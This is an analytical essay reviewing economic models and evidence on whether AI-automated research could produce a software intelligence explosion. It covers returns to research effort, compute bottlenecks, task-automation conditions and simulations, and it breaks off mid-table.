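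The main argument for a higher *r* comes from post-training. Most estimates measure only pre-training gains, although many of the authors they count work on other things, so they include these people's effort but not their results. Forethought cites an analysis in which single post-training innovations often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase, in particular areas. Post-training also needs less compute than pre-training, so a fixed stock of chips should hold it back less.

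Those savings may not continue at the same rate. Developers can improve a given model only so far before they need a better starting model, and gains in one area may not carry over to research. This is why *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* raises *r* by only 45% for post-training.

The estimates for AI mostly measure training efficiency, but the argument for E = *k*A is clearest for inference efficiency. Doubling training efficiency gives a laboratory a better model rather than twice as many AI researchers, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable.

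If better models are worth more than that, the true *r* is higher. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats a doubling of training efficiency as equal to two doublings of the workforce. It bases this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of productivity differences between people, which suggest 2.5. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

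A more cautious approach is to count only the reduction in compute needed to run AI researchers. Scaling rules for language models suggest that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability by a factor of two to four. That could lower the starting value of *r* from 1.4 to about 1. Techniques such as distillation and storing numbers with fewer bits would then raise it to between 1 and 2. This calculation does not require guessing how much intelligence is worth, but it leaves out the reductions for fixed compute and for improvements getting harder over time. Including those could easily put *r* below 1.

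Ord notes that if A measures efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more effective.

Economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In the 17-month calculation, the AI workforce grows 512-fold. At that speed, having to wait for earlier results might become the main obstacle to new ideas, and a fixed λ would then greatly overstate what the extra researchers could do.

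The condition also assumes that labour is the only input to research and that AI can supply all of it. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on whether more labour can make up for scarce experiment compute. In Tadepalli's version of the condition, progress can fade if AI takes over the remaining human tasks too slowly.

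## Can more AI researchers make up for a fixed supply of compute?

AI can supply more research labour, but finding out whether a new training method works requires training a model with it, which takes chips. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run a hundred experiments a month. If AI raises the number of researchers a millionfold, they can choose those experiments more carefully, but they still get only a hundred results a month. Once they choose as well as anyone could, more researchers make no difference. The remaining ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows however many AI researchers there are.

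Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats compute bottlenecks as the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but concludes that the objection is unconvincing. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected a shortage of compute for experiments, but still thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

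### How a fixed input limits output

How much the extra researchers add depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, the production function that Whitfill and Wu use for research has a ceiling:

maximum research effort = starting effort × (1 ÷ γ)<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

Here γ is the weight on compute, which equals compute's share of research spending if the laboratory has chosen the cheapest mix. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The table shows how many times research effort grows when γ is 0.5 and only labour increases:

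| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | none |

The value of 0.7 comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. Epoch AI researchers used it to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought was unsure how they got the tenfold figure, but the growth equation gives a similar result. If λ and β are both 1, a fivefold increase in research effort makes progress five times as fast at first. Progress then slows as improvements become harder to find, and it is back to its original pace by the time software is five times as good.

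The ceiling also depends on compute's share of research spending. If that share is two-thirds instead of half, the ceiling falls from 5 to 2.6 when σ is 0.7, and from 32 to 7.6 when σ is 0.83.

Whitfill and Wu work out what a software explosion would require in each case. In terms of *r*, the returns to research effort:

- If σ is above 1, *r* has to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* × (1 − γ) has to be above 1.
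- If σ is below 1, each improvement has to make the next one easier to find.

If improvements got easier to find, human researchers could set off an intelligence explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

### What laboratories' budgets imply

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Taking logarithms of the rule for the cheapest mix gives

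ln(compute ÷ labour) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute and compute per employee also rises tenfold, σ is 1. If compute per employee rises 380-fold, σ is 2.58.

Much of Whitfill and Wu's data is guesswork. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Pay figures come from company accounts where those exist, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the cloud rental rate for the chips each company probably used. The weakest figure is research compute, which they assume was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

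They estimated σ in two ways. Measuring compute in operations gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for poor data. Measuring it in "near-frontier" experiments, whose size grows with the leading training runs, gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, so the second estimate is best read as roughly zero, which would make extra labour useless without extra experiments.

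The answers differ because operations became cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so many more operations that compute took up a larger share of their spending, which suggests they were replacing labour with compute. If compute is measured in near-frontier experiments instead, its share of spending grew even as its price rose, which suggests companies had no good substitute for it.

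Neither estimate is reliable. If operations were the right measure, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ much, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The near-frontier estimate assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

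When Whitfill and Wu tried other samples and methods, the near-frontier estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. The estimate based on operations fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling, though a high one (about 300-fold with equal weights). They later contributed to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

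### Must experiments grow with the largest models?

Better software can reduce the compute needed for both experiments and AI labour. If training efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If inference efficiency also doubles, they can run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so there is no ceiling, and an explosion again requires only that *r* is above 1. Forethought thinks this completely undermines the objection, which assumes that one essential input stays fixed.

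The reply fails if experiments have to scale with the best models. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of a leading training run. Better software makes both the experimental model and the leading model more capable, but the experiment still takes 1% of the leading run's compute, so the laboratory can't run more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments must scale this way, and that nobody yet knows whether they must.

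Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If algorithmic progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it doesn't seem to have.

This is a good argument, but it has two problems. The world's compute matters less than what the leading laboratories have, and OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final training runs. Part of the measured progress also came from using old discoveries, such as the Transformer, at larger scale, so new discoveries could have slowed without much effect on the trend.

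### Learning more from small experiments

A laboratory could also escape the limit by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

where *x* measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still predict the result at full size. If a run a thousandth the size is good enough, *x* is 1,000. A high but constant *x* doesn't remove the ceiling, because it gives the laboratory the same benefit before and after AI researchers arrive. AI has to keep raising *x*.

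Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies whether improvements transfer from small models to large ones as a key point of dispute. Some encouraging evidence suggests that they can. METR notes that Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was invented for the NanoGPT speedrun and is now widely used. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also show that very small models can reveal which design benefits more from scale. Such models are less useful for estimating how much more, because the estimate for large models depends heavily on the fitted exponents.

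Other ideas fail when researchers scale them up. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Some ideas also look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Reasoning training would probably have seemed a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so small experiments might have led researchers to abandon it.

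One participant in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a forum post, says that a hard compute limit implies that, past some point, researchers learn a tenth as much from an experiment a tenth of the size. Another finds this implausible because it seems too pessimistic for work like the Muon optimizer and too optimistic for reasoning training, where researchers might learn nothing from a small enough model. The answer depends on the average across all research, which nobody has measured.

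### Choosing better experiments

There is better evidence that AI can choose experiments well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight research problems, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models. An AI model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code so that coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

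Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average expert's cost. Its better choices on these problems had the same effect as 2.3 times the computing time. The advantage of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Another year at that rate would have the same effect as a further 16-fold increase in compute and would raise every ceiling in the table by that factor.

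I would be cautious about extending the trend that far. Models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration, so the quality of their solutions is improving more slowly than the speed at which they find good ones. The problems also gave quick, clear feedback. Each attempt ran one experiment at a time, so the 2.3 means reaching a result in less than half the time on the same chip. It doesn't show that a laboratory could do the same research in the same time with less than half the chips, because running experiments side by side leaves fewer chances to learn from one before starting the next.

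AI researchers could also waste less of the compute they have. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested agents on nine research tasks with a simulated chip that replayed recorded runs. Without help, the agents used 52% of the chip's time for necessary work and 22% for unnecessary work, and left it idle for the other 26%. Eliminating all the waste would be like having 1.9 times as much compute (1 ÷ 0.52). A laboratory can make that saving only once. The typical saving may also be smaller, because the study used tasks where waste had persisted.

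Forethought adds that AI researchers could concentrate on work that needs few large experiments, such as better data or better tools around an existing model. METR expects many improvements to post-training and inference to be cheap to check, whereas confirming a change to pre-training on a leading model may take millions of dollars of compute. But some of the cheap work, such as making code run closer to a chip's theoretical speed, has little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could produce a burst of such gains and then run out.

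### Do estimates from ordinary industries apply?

The economic estimates that Forethought considers correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, that range would give ceilings between about 2-fold and 100-fold. Forethought gives several reasons to distrust these figures for AI research.

The most serious problem is probably the narrow range of the data. Studies often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while a software explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. A formula that fits well over a twofold range may be badly wrong over a millionfold one. This doesn't make a high σ more likely, however, because the limit could also be stricter than the formula implies.

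Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that use more of whichever input is plentiful. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks instead of years. That may be true of planning and coding, but a new way of doing research might need testing with experiments.

Factory data also measure the effect of more workers, not the effect of better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee. That is already above the fivefold ceiling for a σ of 0.7. It is only a guess, but it suggests better researchers could get much more out of the same chips.

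Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, mainly because it finds lower ceilings implausible. This is close to assuming the answer, since the disagreement is about how high the ceiling is. Its equal weights also favour a high ceiling.

Forecasts of the outcome differ less than the theoretical arguments do. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, expects compute to be a strong bottleneck but still gives a gain of that size about a 15% chance.

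### A smaller return to research

Ho and Whitfill calculated what fixed compute would do to their own estimates of *r*, using the intermediate case in which σ is 1. There is then no ceiling, but research effort grows more slowly than labour. They put compute's share of research spending between 59% and 75%, with a central value of about two-thirds. Only the remaining third of the weight is on labour, so the value of *r* that matters for an explosion is

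effective *r* = *r* × (1 − 2/3)

This lowers the estimate of *r* from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. An explosion would require an uncorrected *r* above 3.

They also estimated *r* from OpenAI's staff and compute instead of counting published work. In log points a year, software efficiency grew by about 1.1, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85:

*r* ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

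The correction for fixed compute lowers this to about 0.3. This estimate leaves out ideas that OpenAI took from outside researchers. If research effort elsewhere grew more slowly than at OpenAI, the true *r* would be higher.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* lowers *r* from 4 to 3 when experiment compute stops growing, then multiplies by 9/16 and subtracts 0.5, for a final value of about 1.2. With a threefold cut instead, the final value would be 4 ÷ 3 × 9/16 − 0.5 = 0.25.

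How much *r* falls depends on compute's weight. Spending shares measure that weight correctly only if laboratories have chosen the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, which they may not have done if they can't find enough good researchers. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guesses that a fivefold cut in compute would roughly halve the speed of human researchers' progress, which implies a weight of 0.43. Greenblatt's rule of thumb uses a similar weight, 0.45. With that weight, *r* falls by a factor of only 1.8, to 1.04 for language models and 0.69 for vision.

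The correction also assumes that better software doesn't make experiments cheaper. If experiments get cheaper as fast as AI labour does, no correction is needed. If σ is below 1 and experiments must grow with the largest models, even a threefold cut is too small, because extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the forecast but acknowledges that it could hold progress back.

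### Testing the limit directly

Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from new experiments than from further analysis of old data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves the software. They also want tests of whether methods that work in small runs still work in larger ones, and experiments that separate the effects of better data and better algorithms. Few organisations could afford to run the scaling tests at the size of a leading model.

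Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

Doubling one input may be too small a change to reveal σ. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1 and 1.46-fold if it is 2. Few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish these. With a hundred times the labour, the increases are about 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold, and even a rough experiment could tell them apart. A laboratory could try this by giving a team a hundred times as many AI agents, since it can't hire that many people for a trial.

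Researchers have done parts of this work. Patel and Han compared better data with better model design, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how two designs scale, though both studies used small models. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every researcher the same compute and varied who made the decisions, but did not vary labour and compute independently. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials to measure σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they most wanted from laboratories.

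## Is cheaper AI labour enough, or must AI also learn to do more of the work?

AI may not be able to replace all of a laboratory's researchers, even if the laboratory has plenty of compute for experiments. The growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same assumption implies that millions of copies of an AI system could make up for being unable to do part of the job.

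Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, while people can do all of them. Efficiency is the output that a unit of inference compute produces on the tasks AI can do. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. Research needs every task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another (σ is 0.61 in Tadepalli's baseline).

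### Why each kind of progress fails alone

Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and becomes much cheaper to run. Its half of the work becomes abundant, and the human researchers move over to the other half. From then on, the amount they can do there limits the whole laboratory. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol: when productivity rises quickly in some activities and slowly in others that people still need, the slow ones take up a growing share of the cost and hold back the total. In Tadepalli's model, the limit is

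maximum research effort = effort of the human staff alone × (1 ÷ human-only share)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

If AI can do half of the tasks, research effort can rise at most 5.9-fold, however cheap AI labour gets.

Learning to do more of the work is not enough on its own either, for a different reason. If AI learns to do 90% of the tasks instead of half, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work, so each task gets less compute. The laboratory still has the same number of AI researchers, so total research effort can't exceed what they and the human staff could do together.

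The table applies Tadepalli's formula to an invented laboratory whose chips supply the labour of nine AI researchers for every human one. It shows how many times research effort exceeds what the human staff could do alone, before and after a hundredfold gain in efficiency:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Nine AI researchers per person | 900 AI researchers per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
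| 90% | 10 | 200 |
| 99% | 10 | 870 |

At 50% capability, a hundredfold gain in efficiency adds less than 40% to research effort. With only nine AI researchers per person, going from 90% to 99% capability adds nothing. Research effort increases greatly only when both efficiency and capability have improved.

### The two conditions

In the model, efficiency rises in proportion to A<sup>η</sup> and the human-only share of tasks falls in proportion to A<sup>−μ</sup>, where A is the level of AI technology. With λ and β as in the growth equation, a software intelligence explosion requires both

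efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

and

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first condition means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the AI labour that the chips supply, which is the requirement that *r* be above 1, applied to inference efficiency. The second means that each doubling more than doubles the limit set by the human-only tasks. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

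In this model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion is still possible if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks towards zero fast enough. This makes the second condition easier to test, because researchers can estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks now without waiting for full automation.

Nobody can observe A, which has no natural unit. If progress and research effort have both grown steadily, though, the returns become ratios of growth rates:

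efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

### From time horizons to a share of the work

No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The method weights tasks by the hours they take, so one eight-hour task counts as much as eight one-hour tasks. The share of work left to people is then the share of all working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon.

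How fast this share falls depends on how many long tasks there are. Tadepalli assumes that, above some length, the share of hours in longer tasks falls as a power of task length (a Pareto distribution):

human-only share ∝ time horizon<sup>−k</sup>

With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If, for illustration, people still did half of the work at an eight-hour horizon, they would do 20% at 16 hours and 8% at 32.

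The value of *k* is estimated from METR tasks that skilled people completed under timed conditions. Of the 96 tasks, the estimate uses only the 15 that took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the range starts at one hour instead, *k* falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. A study of 246 real software tasks gives a *k* of 1.87, which means each doubling automates 73%. METR's tasks are also a test suite, not a sample of AI researchers' work, so the number of long tasks partly reflects what METR chose to include. Real research may contain many more tasks that take weeks or months.

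### What the calibration gives

Tadepalli combines six inputs. Growth rates are in log points a year:

| Input | Baseline | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | One inference and three training estimates |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Laboratory headcounts since late 2022 |
| Growth of time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | METR's trend since 2023 |
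| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker |
| *k* | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Human completion times |
| σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Epoch AI's model of automation |

Software's share matters because time horizons have also grown through larger training runs, which would stop growing if compute were fixed. The baseline efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The baseline capability returns are

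(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Capability progress was fast enough but efficiency progress was too slow in 37%, the reverse was true in 7%, and both were too slow in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws.

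The capability result is less secure than 3.45 suggests. The median draw is only 2.01, mainly because the baseline values of *k* and σ are both towards the favourable end of their ranges. As a rough check, by Anthropic's figures, the share of its research and development that still needs more than high-level human supervision fell from 99% to 74% between March and August 2026. That is a fall of 0.70 log points a year, while the baseline implies 2.5. Using 0.70 in the formula, and again giving software 46% of the credit, lowers capability returns to 0.96. Anthropic's figures cover only five months and measure what AI does at one company, which may be much less than it could do, but they are a reason not to treat the capability condition as settled.

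### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

The 49% is the share of draws that pass the test, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability. The ranges cover published estimates, mostly from earlier AI development, rather than anyone's considered beliefs about the next few years. The calculation also assumes that the model is correct.

The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws, close to half, largely because the central estimate of efficiency returns is close to 1. With the same spread but a central efficiency rate of 1.17 log points a year, the estimate for inference, it would hold in about 76% of draws. With a central rate of 0.45, which Patel and Han measured in small models with fixed compute, it would hold in about 7%.

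The model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which might stop an explosion even if both conditions held. And it can't describe full automation, because it assumes people always keep some tasks. If AI could do everything, the limit set by human-only tasks would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain.

Superhuman judgement also fits badly. An AI system that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task, as if one brilliant decision were worth some number of ordinary ones. The Radford problem therefore recurs within each task. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model chose experiments better than the best human experts, so this omission may already matter.

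The data also come from different periods. The headcounts start in late 2022, the inference estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the training estimates start in 2012. This mismatch affects the result. Erdil and colleagues get about 1.4 for computer vision by dividing an efficiency rate by the growth in the number of authors over the same years. Dividing the same rate by the growth of laboratory staff during a hiring boom gives 1.07.

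### The most useful number to measure

Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw passes both conditions, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth pass both conditions, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

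Efficiency matters this much because its returns are usually the lower of the two and close to 1, so a modest change can decide the outcome. Published rates also differ by a factor of ten or more. By contrast, knowing exactly how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none of the uncertainty, because the capability condition already holds in 85% of draws. It would be more useful to measure how much inference compute a leading laboratory needs for the same research task each year, and how much research effort produced the saving.

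These percentages depend on the ranges that Tadepalli chose. A laboratory might learn more from measuring experiment compute, but the model can't show this because it has no such input. Within the model, a policymaker could rule out an explosion by lowering efficiency returns by about 6%, to 1. The reduction is small because the baseline is close to the threshold. If efficiency returns were 2.52, the top of the interval, the reduction would have to be 60%.

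### Weak links in the wider economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a similar model for the American economy but put more weight on the tasks that machines can't yet do. They call these tasks weak links because the scarcest essential task limits total output. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did.

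That result doesn't necessarily contradict Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because the two concern different settings. A growing economy can build more machines when it automates more tasks, whereas a laboratory in a software explosion can't add chips and so depends on efficiency to supply the extra labour. The historical estimate is also weak because Jones and Tonetti identified the tasks that firms automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic".

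They forecast slow change by the standards of this debate. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast automation will proceed. In Tadepalli's baseline, software progress alone halves the human-only share of AI research about every seven months. Jones and Tonetti base their automation rates on decades of data from industries that had to buy and install equipment. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to that basis in a related forecast by Jones, whose fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% because they think automation will come sooner. A literature summary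 in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the weak-link view with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

AI research could well lose its weak links before the rest of the economy does, since much of it happens on computers. But even a weak link that makes up a small part of the work can limit research. With σ at 0.61, a laboratory in which people still have to do 10% of the work can raise its research effort at most about 370-fold. If σ were close to zero, so that every task had to keep pace with the others, the limit would be tenfold.

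### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid modelling individual tasks. They ask whether an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement faster, without any more people, chips or data. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1:

- the returns to research effort;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
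- how much more capable AI becomes when training efficiency rises.

They set the first to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They base the third on the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling training efficiency does the same.

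The second quantity is the least certain, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With returns of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep up the pace. Those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

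They estimate the actual gain has been at most about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. If AI had no effect on productivity then and made staff four times as productive later, as Anthropic's employees reported, each point multiplied productivity by 4<sup>1/16</sup> = 1.09. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, which is less than the required doubling. A gain of 15% a point would have required staff to become about nine times as productive.

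Employees probably overestimated the fourfold gain, and labour is only one input to research, so the true average gain per point is likely to be below 9%. A point could still be worth more than that average now. If productivity had gone from double to fourfold over only the last four of the 16 points, each of those four would have been worth 19%, enough to pass the test. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has probably been rising.

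The answer also depends on the efficiency rate, as in Tadepalli's model. Ho's best guess is that training efficiency, including post-training, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, with research inputs still growing threefold, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. The estimate would miss the threshold only if efficiency grew less than about sevenfold a year.

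In a note on the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion could also still come later even if the test fails today. Cunningham and colleagues measure how strong the feedback is now, when people still do much of the research, while Tadepalli's conditions describe where it is heading as the human share shrinks.

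Any acceleration might also be narrow. AI could improve quickly at tasks that a computer can grade, including many that make AI more efficient, but slowly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

### Plentiful agents that can't reach the best ideas

Cheaper AI labour adds little if the laboratory already has more of it than it can use. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn METR's comparison with picking apples into a formula, in which people pick more slowly than agents but can reach the whole tree. The share of possible improvements that nobody has found is

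*a* × e<sup>−(pP + gG)</sup> + (1 − *a*) × e<sup>−pP</sup>

where *a* is the share within the agents' reach, P and G are spending on people and agents, and *p* and *g* measure how quickly each finds improvements. Spending more on agents shrinks only the first term. If *a* is 0.4, even free agents would leave 60% of the original improvements for people to find.

A laboratory should therefore spend on agents first and switch to human researchers once the agents' discoveries become too rare. Each new generation of AI models produces a jump in progress, after which human research continues at the same proportional rate as before. In most models of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, better AI permanently speeds up research.

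Each round of jumps can still lead to another if the improvements agents find let the next generation reach higher. Suppose agents find ten improvements, which let the next generation find 12 more. Those 12 lead to about 14 more, and progress accelerates without people. If the first ten lead to only eight more, the next rounds yield about six and then five, and the agents stop after roughly 50 in total. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured.

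Cunningham and Shetty's examples, which date from early 2026 or earlier, are consistent with AI being able to do only part of the work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people contributed Muon, which cut training time by 21%, while AI systems contributed changes such as replacing slow loops with faster library calls, which saved about 1%. These examples are getting old, and AI has since proved a difficult lower bound on matrix multiplication, although the proof doesn't make training cheaper.

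Tadepalli points out that the apple-picking model assumes abundant AI labour and so leaves out efficiency. Laboratories don't behave as if they had all the AI labour they could use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. More agents presumably still help when a laboratory has many different problems for them, even if adding more to one well-studied problem soon stops being worthwhile.

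### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would settle more of this. To measure efficiency, outsiders need to know the training compute of models released since 2024, ideally with comparisons at several scales, so that they can distinguish better algorithms from the benefits of size. To measure research effort, they need each laboratory's spending on researchers, experiments and inference for research, with an index of input prices, because compute gets cheaper while wages don't. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

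The effect of capability on research is harder to measure. Most studies compare people working with and without AI, but the test depends on how much more people achieve with a slightly better model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring that difference in a randomised trial. A laboratory could give some teams the new model and others the previous one, then compare their progress on real training problems. Cunningham and colleagues also want laboratories to report what share of their technical advances came from AI.

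## How fast and how far could the gains go?

Even if AI research does speed itself up, the acceleration could fade within months or continue until AI is vastly better than it is now. The outcome depends on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, whether progress then accelerates or slows, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought combined estimates of all three in a simulation, which they describe in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

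### Simulating a software explosion

The simulation begins when a laboratory replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold (30 × 30), and the feedback loop then runs on a fixed stock of chips.

Progress speeds up much less than 900-fold, because experiments still need compute and researchers who work in parallel duplicate some effort. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions give labour an exponent of 0.5, and the number of researchers a further exponent of 0.6:

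- thirty times as many researchers make progress 30<sup>0.5 × 0.6</sup> ≈ 2.8 times as fast;
- thirty times the thinking speed makes it 30<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 5.5 times as fast;
- together they make it about 15 times as fast.

A survey of five AI researchers implied that software progress would speed up 10-fold when they guessed the total, and 28-fold when they estimated each source separately. Another method, based on how much researchers thought they would slow down with only a tenth of the compute, gave 21-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements.

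The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
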